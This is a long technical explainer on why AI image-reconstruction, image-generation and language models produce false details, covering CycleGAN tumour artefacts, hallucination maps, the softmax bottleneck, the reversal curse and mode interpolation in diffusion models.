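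For each of the three kinds of model, the share of tumour images in the T1 training set was set at 11 levels from 0% to 100%, giving 33 trained models. CycleGAN's Flair training set stayed half healthy and half tumorous. For the other two models, the share changed in both sets because the images came in pairs. A separate classifier with an accuracy of 80% then labelled each translated test image as showing a tumour or not.

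| Model | Training images | Result as the tumour share changed |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | Unpaired | The share of outputs with tumours rose with the share in the T1 set |
| Conditional GAN | Paired | The classifier's verdicts were steadier, but the pixel error varied |
| L1 loss | Paired | Little change, except for failure on tumours after training with none |

A CycleGAN trained to match only healthy T1 images removed tumours from the scans of sick patients, and one trained to match only tumorous T1 images added tumours to healthy brains. The penalty for failing to recover the original image when translating back did not prevent this, because the first network can hide information in its output that the second uses to restore the original. Even when the classifier correctly labelled every model's output, tumours could shrink or grow depending on the mix of healthy and tumorous images in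 training.

The distribution-matching objective allowed the generator to add or remove tumours, and the unrepresentative data determined which it did. Suppose 50 of 100 source scans have tumours and 80% of the target images do. To match that share exactly, a generator must add tumours to at least 30 of the 50 healthy scans. If 50% of the target images had tumours, that minimum would be zero. But a generator that removed all 50 tumours and added tumours to the 50 healthy scans would match the balanced set just as well as a correct one. Distribution matching alone cannot distinguish the two, however many accurate T1 scans are available.

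CycleGAN and the L1 model differ both in their objectives and in whether their training images were paired, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the objective. The conditional GAN and the L1 model trained on the same pairs, so the conditional GAN's greater sensitivity to the tumour share of the training data suggests that the objective is responsible. The L1 model failed at 0% because it had no tumours to learn from. At 100% it still translated healthy scans well, probably because every slice with a tumour also contains healthy tissue.

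Cohen, Luck and Honari call their example a caricature. Their judge was wrong on a fifth of images, so small differences in its results mean little, and the models are now old. The large effects at the extremes are still convincing because they are visible in the images. The researchers advise against using such translations for diagnosis but do not object to using them as extra training data for other models.

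### Hallucination maps

Tomography builds a picture of the inside of an object from indirect measurements. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) uses the null space to show where a reconstruction went wrong because of its prior, with hallucination maps that split the error into two parts.

Suppose the true image is (3, 1), the measured sum is 4 and a system outputs (1, 4). The part of the output determined by its sum is (2.5, 2.5), but a sum of 4 gives (2, 2), so the measurement-space map is (0.5, 0.5). The output's null-space part is (−1.5, 1.5) and the true one is (1, −1), so the null-space map is (−2.5, 2.5). The two maps add up to the total error, (−2, 3).

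Computing the measurement-space map does not require the true image, and a step that forces the output to fit the measurement removes that part of the error. Here that step would change the output to (0.5, 3.5), whose sum is 4. The null-space error would not change, and computing it requires the true image. In practice, Bhadra and colleagues also count as null space anything the measurement records too faintly to distinguish from noise.

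By this definition, an output with no null-space part contains no null-space hallucination even when it is wrong, as (2, 2) is, so an inaccurate image can have an empty map.

They tried the maps on simulated MRI scans with a third of the usual measurements. One method, a U-Net neural network, was trained on 2,500 images of adult brains. Two other methods used no training images: PLS-TV, which favours images with few changes in brightness, and deep image prior, which fits an untrained network to each measurement. The test sets were 69 more adult images and 69 images of children with epilepsy who had undergone brain surgery. The table gives each method's median similarity to the true image (1 means identical) within the regions its null-space maps flagged.

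| Test images | U-Net | PLS-TV | Deep image prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, as in training | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Children after surgery | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The U-Net filled in the null space well only when the patients resembled those in its training set. On the children's scans, it no longer outperformed the other methods and in some cases produced distinct false structures that they did not. More varied training data would probably reduce this part of the error, but the result depended on training data only because measurements were missing.

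### Why accurate recovery can require instability

Some details are close to the null space but not in it. Suppose the two-pixel example has a second measurement, equal to 0.01 × (x1 − x2). The image (3, 1) now gives 4 and 0.02, while (1, 3) gives 4 and −0.02. With perfect data, a system could tell them apart. To recover both, it must turn a difference of 0.04 in the measurement into a difference of 2.83 in the image (the distance between the two), which amplifies it about 71 times. Noise of −0.04 in the second measurement would make (3, 1) give the same data as (1, 3).

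Gottschling and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose a system recovers two images, x and x′, with errors below η, and their measurements differ by at most η. Then for changes in the measurement no larger than η, its greatest amplification L satisfies:

L ≥ (distance between x and x′ − 2η)/η

In one of the paper's experiments, x′ is x with a small tumour added. The tumour's size is 0.4, but it changes the measurement by only 0.0056. If a network recovers both images to within 0.0056, the formula gives an amplification of about 70. Small changes to the measurement did make the network tested show a tumour that was absent and miss one that was present. A conventional method with a hand-made prior was stable, but the trade-off was that it did not recover the tumour at all.

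The theorem holds for any architecture. Forcing outputs to fit the measurement does not help, because a system that recovers both images perfectly already fits both measurements. Correct training data do not help either, since low error on a pair like this causes the instability. For some problems, Gottschling and colleagues prove that adding two accurate training examples can make a stable method unstable. They also show that random noise can trigger the effect with nonzero probability, but they do not show how often this happens in a clinic.

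### Diffusion models

Many recent systems use a diffusion model as the prior. Such a model learns to remove noise from images, and generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many small steps. To reconstruct an image, the software alternates between using the model to make the image more plausible and correcting the image to better match the measurement.

In *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace fabricated detail to the first of these steps. The two-pixel example shows why the correction may not remove it. Suppose the model's step moves the image from (2, 2) to (2.6, 1.6), which raises the sum from 4 to 4.2. A plain correction lowers both pixels equally, to (2.5, 1.5), which restores the sum but keeps the invented difference. Over many steps, the difference can grow to 2 while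 the output still fits the measurement exactly.

Image systems can produce visible artefacts, which a viewer can often spot in the output alone, or plausible details that the measurement does not support. A standard method illustrated the second risk when it deblurred a face and drew part of a pair of glasses on it. One proposed remedy tests each step of the diffusion model at a slightly shifted version of the image, then applies the resulting, more cautious step to the unshifted image. In a task that hid a large square of each face, human raters preferred the new method in 91.9% of the blind comparisons that did not end in a tie. On more varied photographs, most comparisons were ties. The tests did not include medical scans, and the outputs that raters preferred could still contain fabricated details.

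Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, instead ask how much error the measurement makes unavoidable. They work with the feasible set, which contains all realistic images that fit a given measurement. For two non-negative pixels with a measured sum of 4, this set runs from (4, 0) to (0, 4), a distance of 5.66. Any single image a system returns is at least 2.83 from one end of the set, and only (2, 2) limits the largest possible error to 2.83.

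Their algorithms estimate the size of this set from a model of the scanner and a collection of realistic images, without the patient's true image. The estimate depends on the quality of the collection, so if no image in it shows a rare abnormality, the set will look smaller than it is.

Rates of false detail are hard to obtain for diffusion models in clinical use. According to *HalluGen* (2025), one reason is that experts have to label the false details, which is expensive, and they often disagree. Iagaru and colleagues quote a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning product for faster MRI that is not presented as a diffusion model. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, yet new artefacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences. An artefact is not necessarily a fabrication, but some of these looked like lesions.

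### Testing a reconstruction

The tester first checks whether the output fits the measurement, by applying a model of the camera or scanner to the output and comparing the result with the real data. If the measured sum of two values is 4, with noise of about 0.1, an output of (3, 2) fails. A failure means that the output contradicts the input or that the model of the camera or scanner is wrong. Both (3, 1) and (1, 3) pass, so this test can't show which is correct.

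Next, the tester isolates the part of the output that the measurement does not determine. For a linear system, the tester does this by removing the determined part, which does not require the true image. The exact calculation may be too slow for large images, but faster approximations exist. To test a single suspicious detail more directly, the tester can edit it out of the reconstruction and apply the scanner model again. If the edited image fits the data as well as the original did, the measurement cannot confirm the detail. Iagaru and colleagues prove that a system can transfer a false detail into an image only if the detail is almost invisible in the measurement, so the undetermined part is the place to look for false details. A detail that fails the test may still be real, but the evidence for it comes from the prior.

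If the system uses random numbers, the tester should produce several reconstructions from the same measurement. Suppose a lesion appears in 12 of 20. Even with its prior, the system cannot determine from the measurement whether the lesion is there. A doctor shown only one of those 12 images would not see this uncertainty. A system that always returns the same image for a given measurement needs a different comparison, for example with versions trained on other patients.

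Agreement among samples does not prove that a detail is real. If the left pixel was brighter in every training image, all 20 samples may be close to (3, 1) when the truth is (1, 3). The samples all fit the measurement, and they hardly vary because they share a prior. Iagaru and colleagues warn that low variation can make a hallucination look like a high-confidence feature. They also prove that a system whose outputs fit the measurement but cluster too tightly will transfer small false details. Wide variation is therefore more informative than narrow variation, which may only reflect a narrow training set.

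Agreement between different methods is better evidence, but the methods can share a fault too. In Bhadra and colleagues' simulation, the U-Net and both untrained methods produced the same false structure because of an error in the measurements. Further measurement is more reliable. In the Deep Resolve Boost examples, doctors compared the suspicious areas with other scans from the same examination and found no lesions there.

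## Checking whether a language model's structure can represent the answer

The question "How many Ds are in DEEPSEEK?" includes all the information needed to answer it, unlike a scan that lacks the detail a doctor needs. A reward for guessing can explain why a language model answers instead of abstaining, but not why it fails to find an answer that can be worked out from the prompt. The model family may be unable to express that answer, as with the trigram model, which receives only the previous two words, "out of".

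Modern models receive much more of the prompt, but their structure still limits what they receive of each word, how much information one layer can pass on, and which words they can rank first. They also make mistakes when remembering a single bit or reversing a fact. These look like mistakes caused by structure, but the model family can express the right answer and training fails to find it.

### Letters hidden inside tokens

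A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. Software called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list and replaces each token with its number on the list. According to Kalai and colleagues, DEEPSEEK becomes D/EEP/SEE/K. The model receives four numbers, and nothing about the number for EEP indicates that the token contains two Es and a P.

The model could still learn from other text which letters each token contains, then add the one D in the first token to the zero in the other three. But 100,000 tokens and 26 letters require 2.6 million letter counts, and people rarely write out the spelling of a fragment like EEP. Tokenisation therefore makes the answer harder to learn but not impossible to represent. The trigram model has a more serious limitation, because it receives exactly the same input after "She" and "He".

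In May 2025, Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet counted letters about as badly as DeepSeek-V3, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. A wrong answer given only as "2" looks just like a correct one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counted letters reliably by spelling out the word and checking each letter in turn, which gave every letter its own place in the text.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that R1 is a better model for this task than V3, assuming the two had similar training data. They accept that V3 may also have failed because such questions were rare in its training text, but consider this less important because reasoning models count correctly.

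The prompt's instruction to "just say the number with no commentary" complicates the comparison, because it left V3 no room to spell out the word, while R1 could do so before answering. V3 might have counted correctly if it could have written out the letters. These results are also from 2025, so diagnosing a newer model requires repeating the test on it.

### Combining two facts in one layer

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head gathers information from other tokens. It scores their relevance, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and outputs a weighted average of vectors (lists of numbers) computed from the tokens.

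*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies whether one such layer can look up a fact and use the result to look up another. Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of n people and each mother's profession, and the model must give the profession of John's mother. If g gives a person's mother and f gives a mother's profession, the answer is f(g(John)). Applying one function to the output of another is called function composition.

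Suppose the layer has H heads, each head outputs d numbers, and the layer calculates with a precision of p bits. The theorem states that the layer cannot answer every such question correctly if:

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

If R is the difference between the two sides, the layer's error rate, averaged over all possible functions and questions, is at least R/(3n log₂ n).

The proof replaces the layer with three people. Faye knows every mother's profession, Grace knows who everyone's mother is, and Xavier has to answer the question about John. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace tells him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know this, so her message has to let Xavier work out the profession of any woman who might be John's mother.

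With four mothers and four possible professions, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible versions of f, and Faye needs 8 bits to tell Xavier which is true. If she can send only 7 bits, she has 128 different messages, so at least two versions must share a message. Those versions disagree about at least one mother. If that mother is John's, Xavier cannot tell which profession is right. In general, with n mothers and n possible professions, Faye needs n log₂ n bits.

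An attention layer sends Xavier much the same kind of message. At the token for John, each head's output has the form:

(F + G + X)/(F′ + G′ + X′)

The top line adds up the weighted vectors, and the bottom line adds up the weights. F and F′ come from the tokens that state the professions, so Faye could calculate them without knowing who John's mother is. F is d numbers and F′ is one number, each with p bits, so H heads give H(d + 1)p bits in total. If this is less than n log₂ n, a layer that always answered correctly would let Xavier succeed with fewer bits than he needs, which is impossible.

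For example, a layer with 8 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16-bit precision can pass on 8 × 65 × 16 = 8,320 bits. The table compares this with the number of bits that prompts of different lengths require.

| People in the list (n) | Bits required | Lowest possible error rate under the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4,608 | No limit |
| 1,024 | 10,240 | 6.25% |
| 4,096 | 49,152 | 27.7% |

The bound never exceeds one third, no matter how long the list is. A layer with 96 heads and 128 numbers per head can pass on 198,144 bits, so the theorem applies to it only once n reaches about 14,400, which would require a prompt containing nearly 29,000 facts.

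The theorem therefore places no limit on most ordinary prompts. But real layers may fail much earlier, because the proof allows Faye to use the best possible code. An attention head can only send weighted sums, which Peng and colleagues point out are a poor way to store many separate facts. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the argument from attention to one-layer state-space models, which process text by updating a running summary of it.

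### What more layers and written steps change

A second layer can remove the obstacle. In the first layer, the token for John collects the name Helen, and in the second it uses that name to find her profession. This is like Faye learning who John's mother is before sending her message. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not hold for more than one layer. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) treats each layer as one round of communication and shows that a chain of L functions is hard for a transformer with L layers. Longer chains therefore need more layers, but this result gives no reason to expect a model with dozens of layers to fail on a two-step question.

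Writing out intermediate steps has a similar effect. Once the model has written "John's mother is Helen", it only needs to look up Helen.

For long chains that apply the same function repeatedly, Peng and colleagues prove that a single layer needs a number of written steps at least proportional to √(n/(Hdp)), where n is the number of entries in the list. Quadrupling the number of entries doubles this minimum. But the constant in the proof is 1/100, and Hdp is 8,192 for the layer with 8 heads, so the minimum stays below one step until the list has about 82 million entries. The result rules out a shortcut that works at every size, but it sets no useful minimum for prompts of a realistic length.

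Another of their arguments applies to transformers with any fixed number of layers. They show that a computer could reproduce a transformer's single pass over a prompt with very little working memory, which grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. This is enough to keep track of a few positions in the text. Under a widely accepted but unproven conjecture in complexity theory, it is not enough to decide in every case whether a list of one-way flights connects two cities, or to work out the result of an arbitrary network of arithmetic operations. These limits appear only for sufficiently large problems, and nobody knows how large. A model can get around them by writing out intermediate steps, because the text serves as additional memory.

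Peng and colleagues use this argument to explain experiments by Dziri and colleagues, in which transformers got worse at multiplication and logic puzzles as the number of steps increased. It is a weak explanation for multiplication, because someone multiplying two long numbers column by column only has to remember a few positions and a short carry. Even if transformers cannot solve the general problem, they may still be able to solve this special case.

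They also tried six short puzzles on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard before 21 January 2024. In one, Aig is the son of Bef, Caf is the son of Aig, and the model has to say whether Aig has any grandchildren. All three models answered "Yes", although the prompt doesn't contain enough information to tell. In another, the correct answer was an age difference of six years, but GPT-4 and Bard both answered eight.

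The theorems do not explain these reasonable-looking answers, since the puzzles involve only three or four people and the models had many layers and could reason step by step. For two of the six puzzles, the right answer was that there was not enough information, so the errors on those two may be failures to abstain.

### Words that the output layer cannot rank first

A language model predicts the next word from a single vector, the hidden state h after its last layer. Each word in the vocabulary has a fixed vector w. The word's logit is the dot product h·w, the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two vectors. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

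If the vectors have too few dimensions, some answers can never be the single most likely one. Suppose each vector is a single number, with −1 for "cold", 0 for "warm" and 1 for "hot". "Hot" ranks first when h is positive, and "cold" ranks first when h is negative. "Warm" can at best tie with the other two, when h is 0 and each has a probability of one third. This limit remains even if the answer in every training example is "warm". Adding a second number to each vector would remove it.

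Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, state the limit in general terms using a table A. It has a row for each context and a column for each word, and each cell holds the logarithm of the word's true probability in that context. The rank of a table is the smallest number of its rows from which all the others can be built by scaling and adding. A model with vectors of length d can only produce tables of logits with rank d or less. If d < rank(A) − 1, the model must give wrong probabilities in at least one context. The −1 is there because adding the same number to every logit in a row leaves the probabilities unchanged.

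Nobody knows the rank of a natural language, but Yang and colleagues hypothesize that it is high. They note that models at the time used vectors of a few hundred numbers for vocabularies of around 100,000 words. *MultiHashFormer* (2026), a paper on hash-based language models, still derives the limit in the same form.

Their remedy, a mixture of softmaxes, computes several sets of probabilities from different hidden states and averages them. On a standard collection of text, it reduced perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. Perplexity is the number of equally likely words that would give the same average penalty, so lower is better. Later work by Parthiban and colleagues found that rank alone could not explain the improvement, so it does not confirm the hypothesis about rank. A slightly wrong probability also need not lead a model to make a false statement.

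Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, identify particular words that the output layer cannot rank correctly. Their example is a jester who debates whether to bow to the woman or the king first, and the next word has to name the one he chose. "King" and "woman" should both be likely. But the vectors for related words tend to form a parallelogram:

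king + woman = queen + man

Multiplying both sides by h gives the same relation between the logits:

h·king + h·woman = h·queen + h·man

If "king" and "woman" both had higher logits than "queen" and "man", the left side would be larger than the right, which contradicts the equation. So no hidden state can give "king" and "woman" the two highest logits, whatever the length of the vectors.

For example, let man = (0, 0), woman = (0, 1), king = (1, 0) and queen = (1, 1). With h = (2, 2), "queen" has a logit of 4, "king" and "woman" have 2, and "man" has 0. If these are the only four words, "queen" has a probability of 78% and the two correct words have 10.5% each. If "king" and "woman" are each right half the time, the logarithmic penalty is lowest at h = (0, 0), where every word has a probability of 25%. A program that samples from these probabilities then prints "queen" or "man" half the time.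 The resulting sentence looks normal but names someone the jester was not considering.

In real models the relation is only approximate. Chang and McCallum consider a case in which the two sums of logits can differ by up to 0.2. On average, the logits of "king" and "woman" can then be at most 0.1 higher than those of "queen" and "man", so the correct words can be at most about 11% more probable. The problem also arises only when two acceptable words are at opposite corners. A hidden state of (10, −10) gives "king" nearly all the probability, so the parallelogram does not explain a wrong answer to a question with one right answer.

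The test used sentences that mention two related words and end with one of them. In one example, the speaker has visited both Paris and Germany and is about to name the favourite. The word vectors for Paris and Germany are opposite corners of a parallelogram whose other corners are France and Berlin. After training on similar sentences with other words, the ordinary version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, gave Paris a probability of 89%, France 4.5% and Germany 3.3%. A version with several hidden states gave Paris 54%, Germany 39% and France 6%.

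On the validation sentences, the ordinary version had a perplexity of 2.30 for words at opposite corners of the parallelogram, compared with 1.74 for the version with several hidden states. For words on the same side, which a single hidden state can rank together, the perplexities were much closer, at 2.11 and 1.92. This pattern fits the geometric explanation well. However, the researchers kept the word vectors fixed to prevent the models from memorising the training words, so the ordinary version could not adjust the parallelogram.

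Another remedy is to score words that already occur in the prompt separately from the rest of the vocabulary. The prompt in the jester example contains "king" and "woman" but not "queen" or "man". *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports that this reduced hallucination in GPT-2's text completions, partly because the model copied more names from the prompt. In summaries by another small model, a combination of such methods raised an automatic measure of factual consistency by 2 points. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that the output layer contributes to some fabrications in practice. The paper also reports that GPT-3.5, a much larger model, had not completely overcome the bottleneck.

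### Losing track of one bit

A model can also fail at a task that its structure can represent. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained models to remember a single bit. Their training strings consist of the instructions "write", "ignore" and "read", each followed by 0 or 1. The digit after "read" must match the one that followed the most recent "write". For example, after "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the next digit must be 0.

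The strings had 512 symbols, and 80% of the randomly chosen instructions were "ignore". The researchers then tested the models on over 300,000 strings with 98% "ignore" instructions, and on others with only 10%. In the 98% strings, the model usually had to look much further back, because a "write" occurred about once in every hundred instructions instead of once in ten.

Transformers could appear perfect on new strings like those they had trained on, but they made scattered errors on both groups of unusual strings. The wrong digits were still 0s and 1s, so they looked no different from correct ones. The error rate varied between training runs and even within a run. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running memory as it reads, made no errors in any of 100 runs, even with a twentieth as many training examples.

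The training strings contained no errors, so false data cannot be the cause. Liu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can do the task perfectly, so the approximation error is zero, but training does not reliably find the right parameters. The data are partly at fault because the unusual strings were rare in training. But the LSTM made no errors after training on the same kind of strings, so the transformer's structure must also matter.

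One possible reason is that softmax spreads attention too thinly. If the correct position scores 5 higher than every other position, it receives 94% of the weight among 10 positions but only 23% among 512. Sharper attention reduced errors by about a factor of ten but did not eliminate them. Some errors may remain because even a head that attends to only one position can pick the wrong one unless its parameters satisfy an exact condition.

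Liu and colleagues found similar errors in language models with around 10 billion parameters when they turned the task into ordinary sentences, and the errors became more common in longer texts. They suggest that such glitches sometimes cause a model to contradict its prompt. This is plausible, but they did not trace any particular fabrication to this cause.

### Facts learned in only one direction

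Training can also leave a model able to state a fact in one direction but not the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote 30 versions of each sentence, all with the name before the description. For other people, the description came first. The table shows how often the largest version of GPT-3 then answered correctly.

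| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a question gave the description, the model assigned no higher a probability to the correct name than to a random name from the training set. Larger models, more data and examples of other facts in both orders did not help.

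GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It named a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked about the same pairs in reverse, it named the child in only 33%, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained and the model may have withheld some answers for privacy. But Llama-1 models without any post-training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

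The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so they could do the logic. They could also produce a name from a description when training used that order. The training objective is a more likely cause of the failure. Training a model to predict "director" after "Daphne Barrington" teaches it to produce the description from the name, but does not make the name more probable after the description.

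Later results support this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A different fine-tuning objective also improved Llama itself by about 70 points, which is more informative because GLM and Llama differ in other ways.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, instead trained models on each text both forwards and backwards. They kept names intact, so a sentence ending in "Daphne Barrington" would begin with that name when reversed. This gave far better results on reversal tasks than ordinary training with the same amount of computation. They argue that more text alone does not solve the problem, because most facts are mentioned too rarely to appear in both orders.

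The reversal curse is therefore a structural problem that comes from what training optimises, which is part of the problem framing. Adding a reversed sentence to the data fixes the problem for one fact, but training on the same documents with a different objective can fix it for many.

### How to run the check

The tester first puts all the necessary facts in the prompt, preferably facts about invented people so that the model cannot rely on memory. If this removes the errors, the model either lacked the facts or could not retrieve them, as in the reversal curse. If the errors remain, the tester keeps the facts and the question the same and makes the following changes one at a time.

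| Suspected difficulty | What to change |
|---|---|
| Letters hidden inside tokens | Put spaces between the letters and confirm that the tokeniser separates them |
| Too many steps in one pass | Compare answers with and without written steps |
| Too few layers | Train small models that differ only in their number of layers |
| Errors in arithmetic | Give the model a calculator |

Suppose a model answers 58 of 100 two-step questions correctly when it must reply with the answer alone. It gets 98% and 97% right when asked about the two steps separately. If these errors are independent, it should get about 0.98 × 0.97 = 95% of the combined questions right. If its score rises to 94 when it is allowed to write out the steps, its main difficulty is combining the two steps without writing anything down.

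This result suggests a structural limit but does not prove one. Training text may contain more worked solutions than bare answers to such questions, so the model may do better with written steps only because it was trained on more of them. Spelling out a word separates its letters, but it can also make the question more familiar. A useful control is to have the model write an equal amount of irrelevant text before it answers. If this does not improve the score, the gain depends on the content of the steps and not just on the extra computation.

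It is better to use one model and change only whether it may write out its steps. Comparing an ordinary model with a reasoning model is less reliable because their training also differs. If DeepSeek-R1 succeeds where DeepSeek-V3 fails, the cause could be the written steps, the additional training or both.

Depth is harder to test, because one can't just add layers to a finished model and expect it to work. Larger models in the same series usually differ in more than depth. Training small models of different depths from scratch on the same examples allows a cleaner comparison, but a failure still doesn't show that no suitable parameters exist. The flip-flop transformers, for example, made errors on a task they could have represented perfectly. Proving that a model can't represent the answer requires an argument that covers every setting of the parameters, such as the one about the parallelogram.

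Giving a language model a calculator separates errors in setting up a calculation from errors in carrying it out. If the model enters the right numbers and operations and its answers are now correct, its earlier errors were in the arithmetic. If it enters the wrong ones, the answer will still be wrong even though the arithmetic is exact.

These changes can also fix the problem even when its cause remains uncertain. A company that only needs correct totals can use a calculator without finding out why the model got them wrong. Switching to a reasoning model needs more care, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made models abstain less often. The tester should therefore repeat the check with a necessary fact removed from the prompt, to see whether the new model invents it.

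## Checking whether a smooth generator is asked for separate kinds of output

An image generator's structure can also be poorly suited to its task. Real images often fall into separate groups with nothing valid between them. For example, no real playing card is halfway between a six and a seven. Neural networks normally compute continuous functions, so a small change in the input changes the output only a little. A network that produces faces for some inputs and bedrooms for others must therefore produce hybrids for some inputs in between.

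The generators in this section start from random numbers, so there is no input image to compare an output with, as there is in reconstruction from measurements. An output counts as false if it lies outside every group of real examples.

### Generators that work in one pass

Generative adversarial networks, the usual image generators before diffusion models, are the simplest case. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called noise, into an image in a single pass. The noise usually comes from one normal or uniform distribution without gaps. A continuous generator maps this connected set of inputs to a connected set of outputs, so the outputs cannot form separate groups.

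*Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh, 2018) gives an example in which the noise is a number between −1 and 1 and the only real data values are −2 and 2. A smooth generator that outputs −2 for some noise and 2 for other noise must also output every value in between. If its slope never exceeds 20, the change from −2 to 2 takes up an interval of noise at least 4/20 = 0.2 wide. The whole noise range is 2 wide, so at least 10% of the outputs are false. Allowing a slope of 200 reduces this minimum to 1%, but no finite slope reduces it to zero. The generator could avoid false outputs by producing only 2, but it would then miss half of the data.

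Khayatkhoei and colleagues trained a smooth generator on 20,000 images of faces and 20,000 of bedrooms, and some of its outputs combined a face with a bedroom. They then used five smaller generators, each of which learned to produce a different kind of image. This removed the hybrids, but when the software used all five equally often, the surplus generators produced other meaningless images. Learning how often to use each generator fixed this. The score on a standard measure of realism improved modestly, from 8.30 to 7.67 (lower is better), but that measure does not count hybrids.

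Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, derive a limit on precision, the share of outputs that fall within the real groups. Suppose that two equally common groups are a distance D apart, the noise is normally distributed, and the generator has a slope of at most L and produces both groups equally often. Its precision α then satisfies:

α + D/(L√(2π)) × exp(−Φ⁻¹(α/2)²/2) ≤ 1

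Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For D = 4 and L = 20, precision cannot exceed about 92%. More groups mean more borders to cross. In a toy test with 25 widely separated groups, precision fell close to zero.

False outputs tend to come from noise values where the generator's output changes fastest, so Tanielian and colleagues discard those outputs. In a test with nine groups, keeping the 70% of outputs with the slowest change gave almost perfect precision. On handwritten digits, discarding 20% raised precision from 91.2% to 93.3% but lowered the share of real data covered from 93.7% to 91.8%. The digits where the output changed fastest included shapes that resembled both a 0 and a 6. Giving the generator a class label also helps because the label selects a group, although one class can itself contain separate groups.

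### The score of two separate groups

A diffusion model works in many small steps. At each step, a network estimates the score, which is the derivative of the logarithm of the probability density. The score gives the direction in which data become more likely and how quickly they do so.

Suppose the data form two equal normal groups centred on −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their density is proportional to:

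exp(−(x − 1)²/0.02) + exp(−(x + 1)²/0.02)

Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives:

score(x) = 100 × (tanh(100x) − x)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at zero, so the slope of the score at the midpoint is 100 × (100 − 1) = 9,900. Between x = −0.03 and x = 0.03, the score rises from −96.5 to 96.5, so a point just to either side of the middle moves firmly away from it.

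A one-pass generator would need a far steeper slope to reproduce these two groups exactly. The slope would have to be at least 0.1 × e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁰, according to a formula in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's experiments, diffusion models produced separate groups even though the network's slope stayed relatively small, because many gentle steps can add up to a steep overall change.

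Even so, training barely penalizes a network for failing to learn a slope of 9,900. The midpoint is ten standard deviations from both groups, and the density there is about 4 × 10⁻²² of its peak. Training examples almost never fall there, so a wrong score at the midpoint adds almost nothing to the penalty. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) proves that, when little noise remains, a gently sloping straight line through the middle is close to the smoothest curve that keeps the training error small. In Chen's experiments, small networks learned nearly this curve.

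Chen's simplest example has only two training values, −1 and 1. After the addition of noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, they have exactly the distribution above. Suppose the network learns a slope of 25 between −0.8 and 0.8, and approximately the right score elsewhere. Chen's solution for removing the remaining noise then gives:

| Noisy value | True score | Learned score | Final value with true score | Final value with learned score |
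|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.025 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.72 | 28 | 18 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

(The solution assumes that the gentle stretch continues to start two standard deviations from each training value as the noise shrinks.)

At this noise level, about 2.3% of noisy values lie between −0.8 and 0.8. The true score returns them to −1 or 1, while the learned score leaves them in between, mostly close to one end.

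### Mode interpolation and the true-score control

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, looked for this effect in trained models. A mode is a peak in the data distribution. They call it mode interpolation when a model generates samples between modes, where real data have almost no probability.

A diffusion model trained on 50,000 numbers from three normally distributed groups, centred on 1, 2 and 3 with a standard deviation of 0.05 each, generated some samples that fell between neighbouring groups. These errors were rare, so 100 million samples were generated to make them visible. When the third group was moved from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell in the wider gap than between 1 and 2. More training data and more sampling steps also reduced the number of false samples. With 25 groups in a square grid, false samples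 appeared only between nearest neighbours.

The researchers replaced the network's learned score with the true score, which they could calculate because the data came from a known formula. They kept the rest of the generation process the same, and the samples between groups disappeared. The random starting noise and the step-by-step procedure are therefore not sufficient to cause those samples, which leaves the difference between the learned and true scores as the remaining explanation. When plotted, the learned score changed more smoothly between groups than the true score, which had sharp jumps there.

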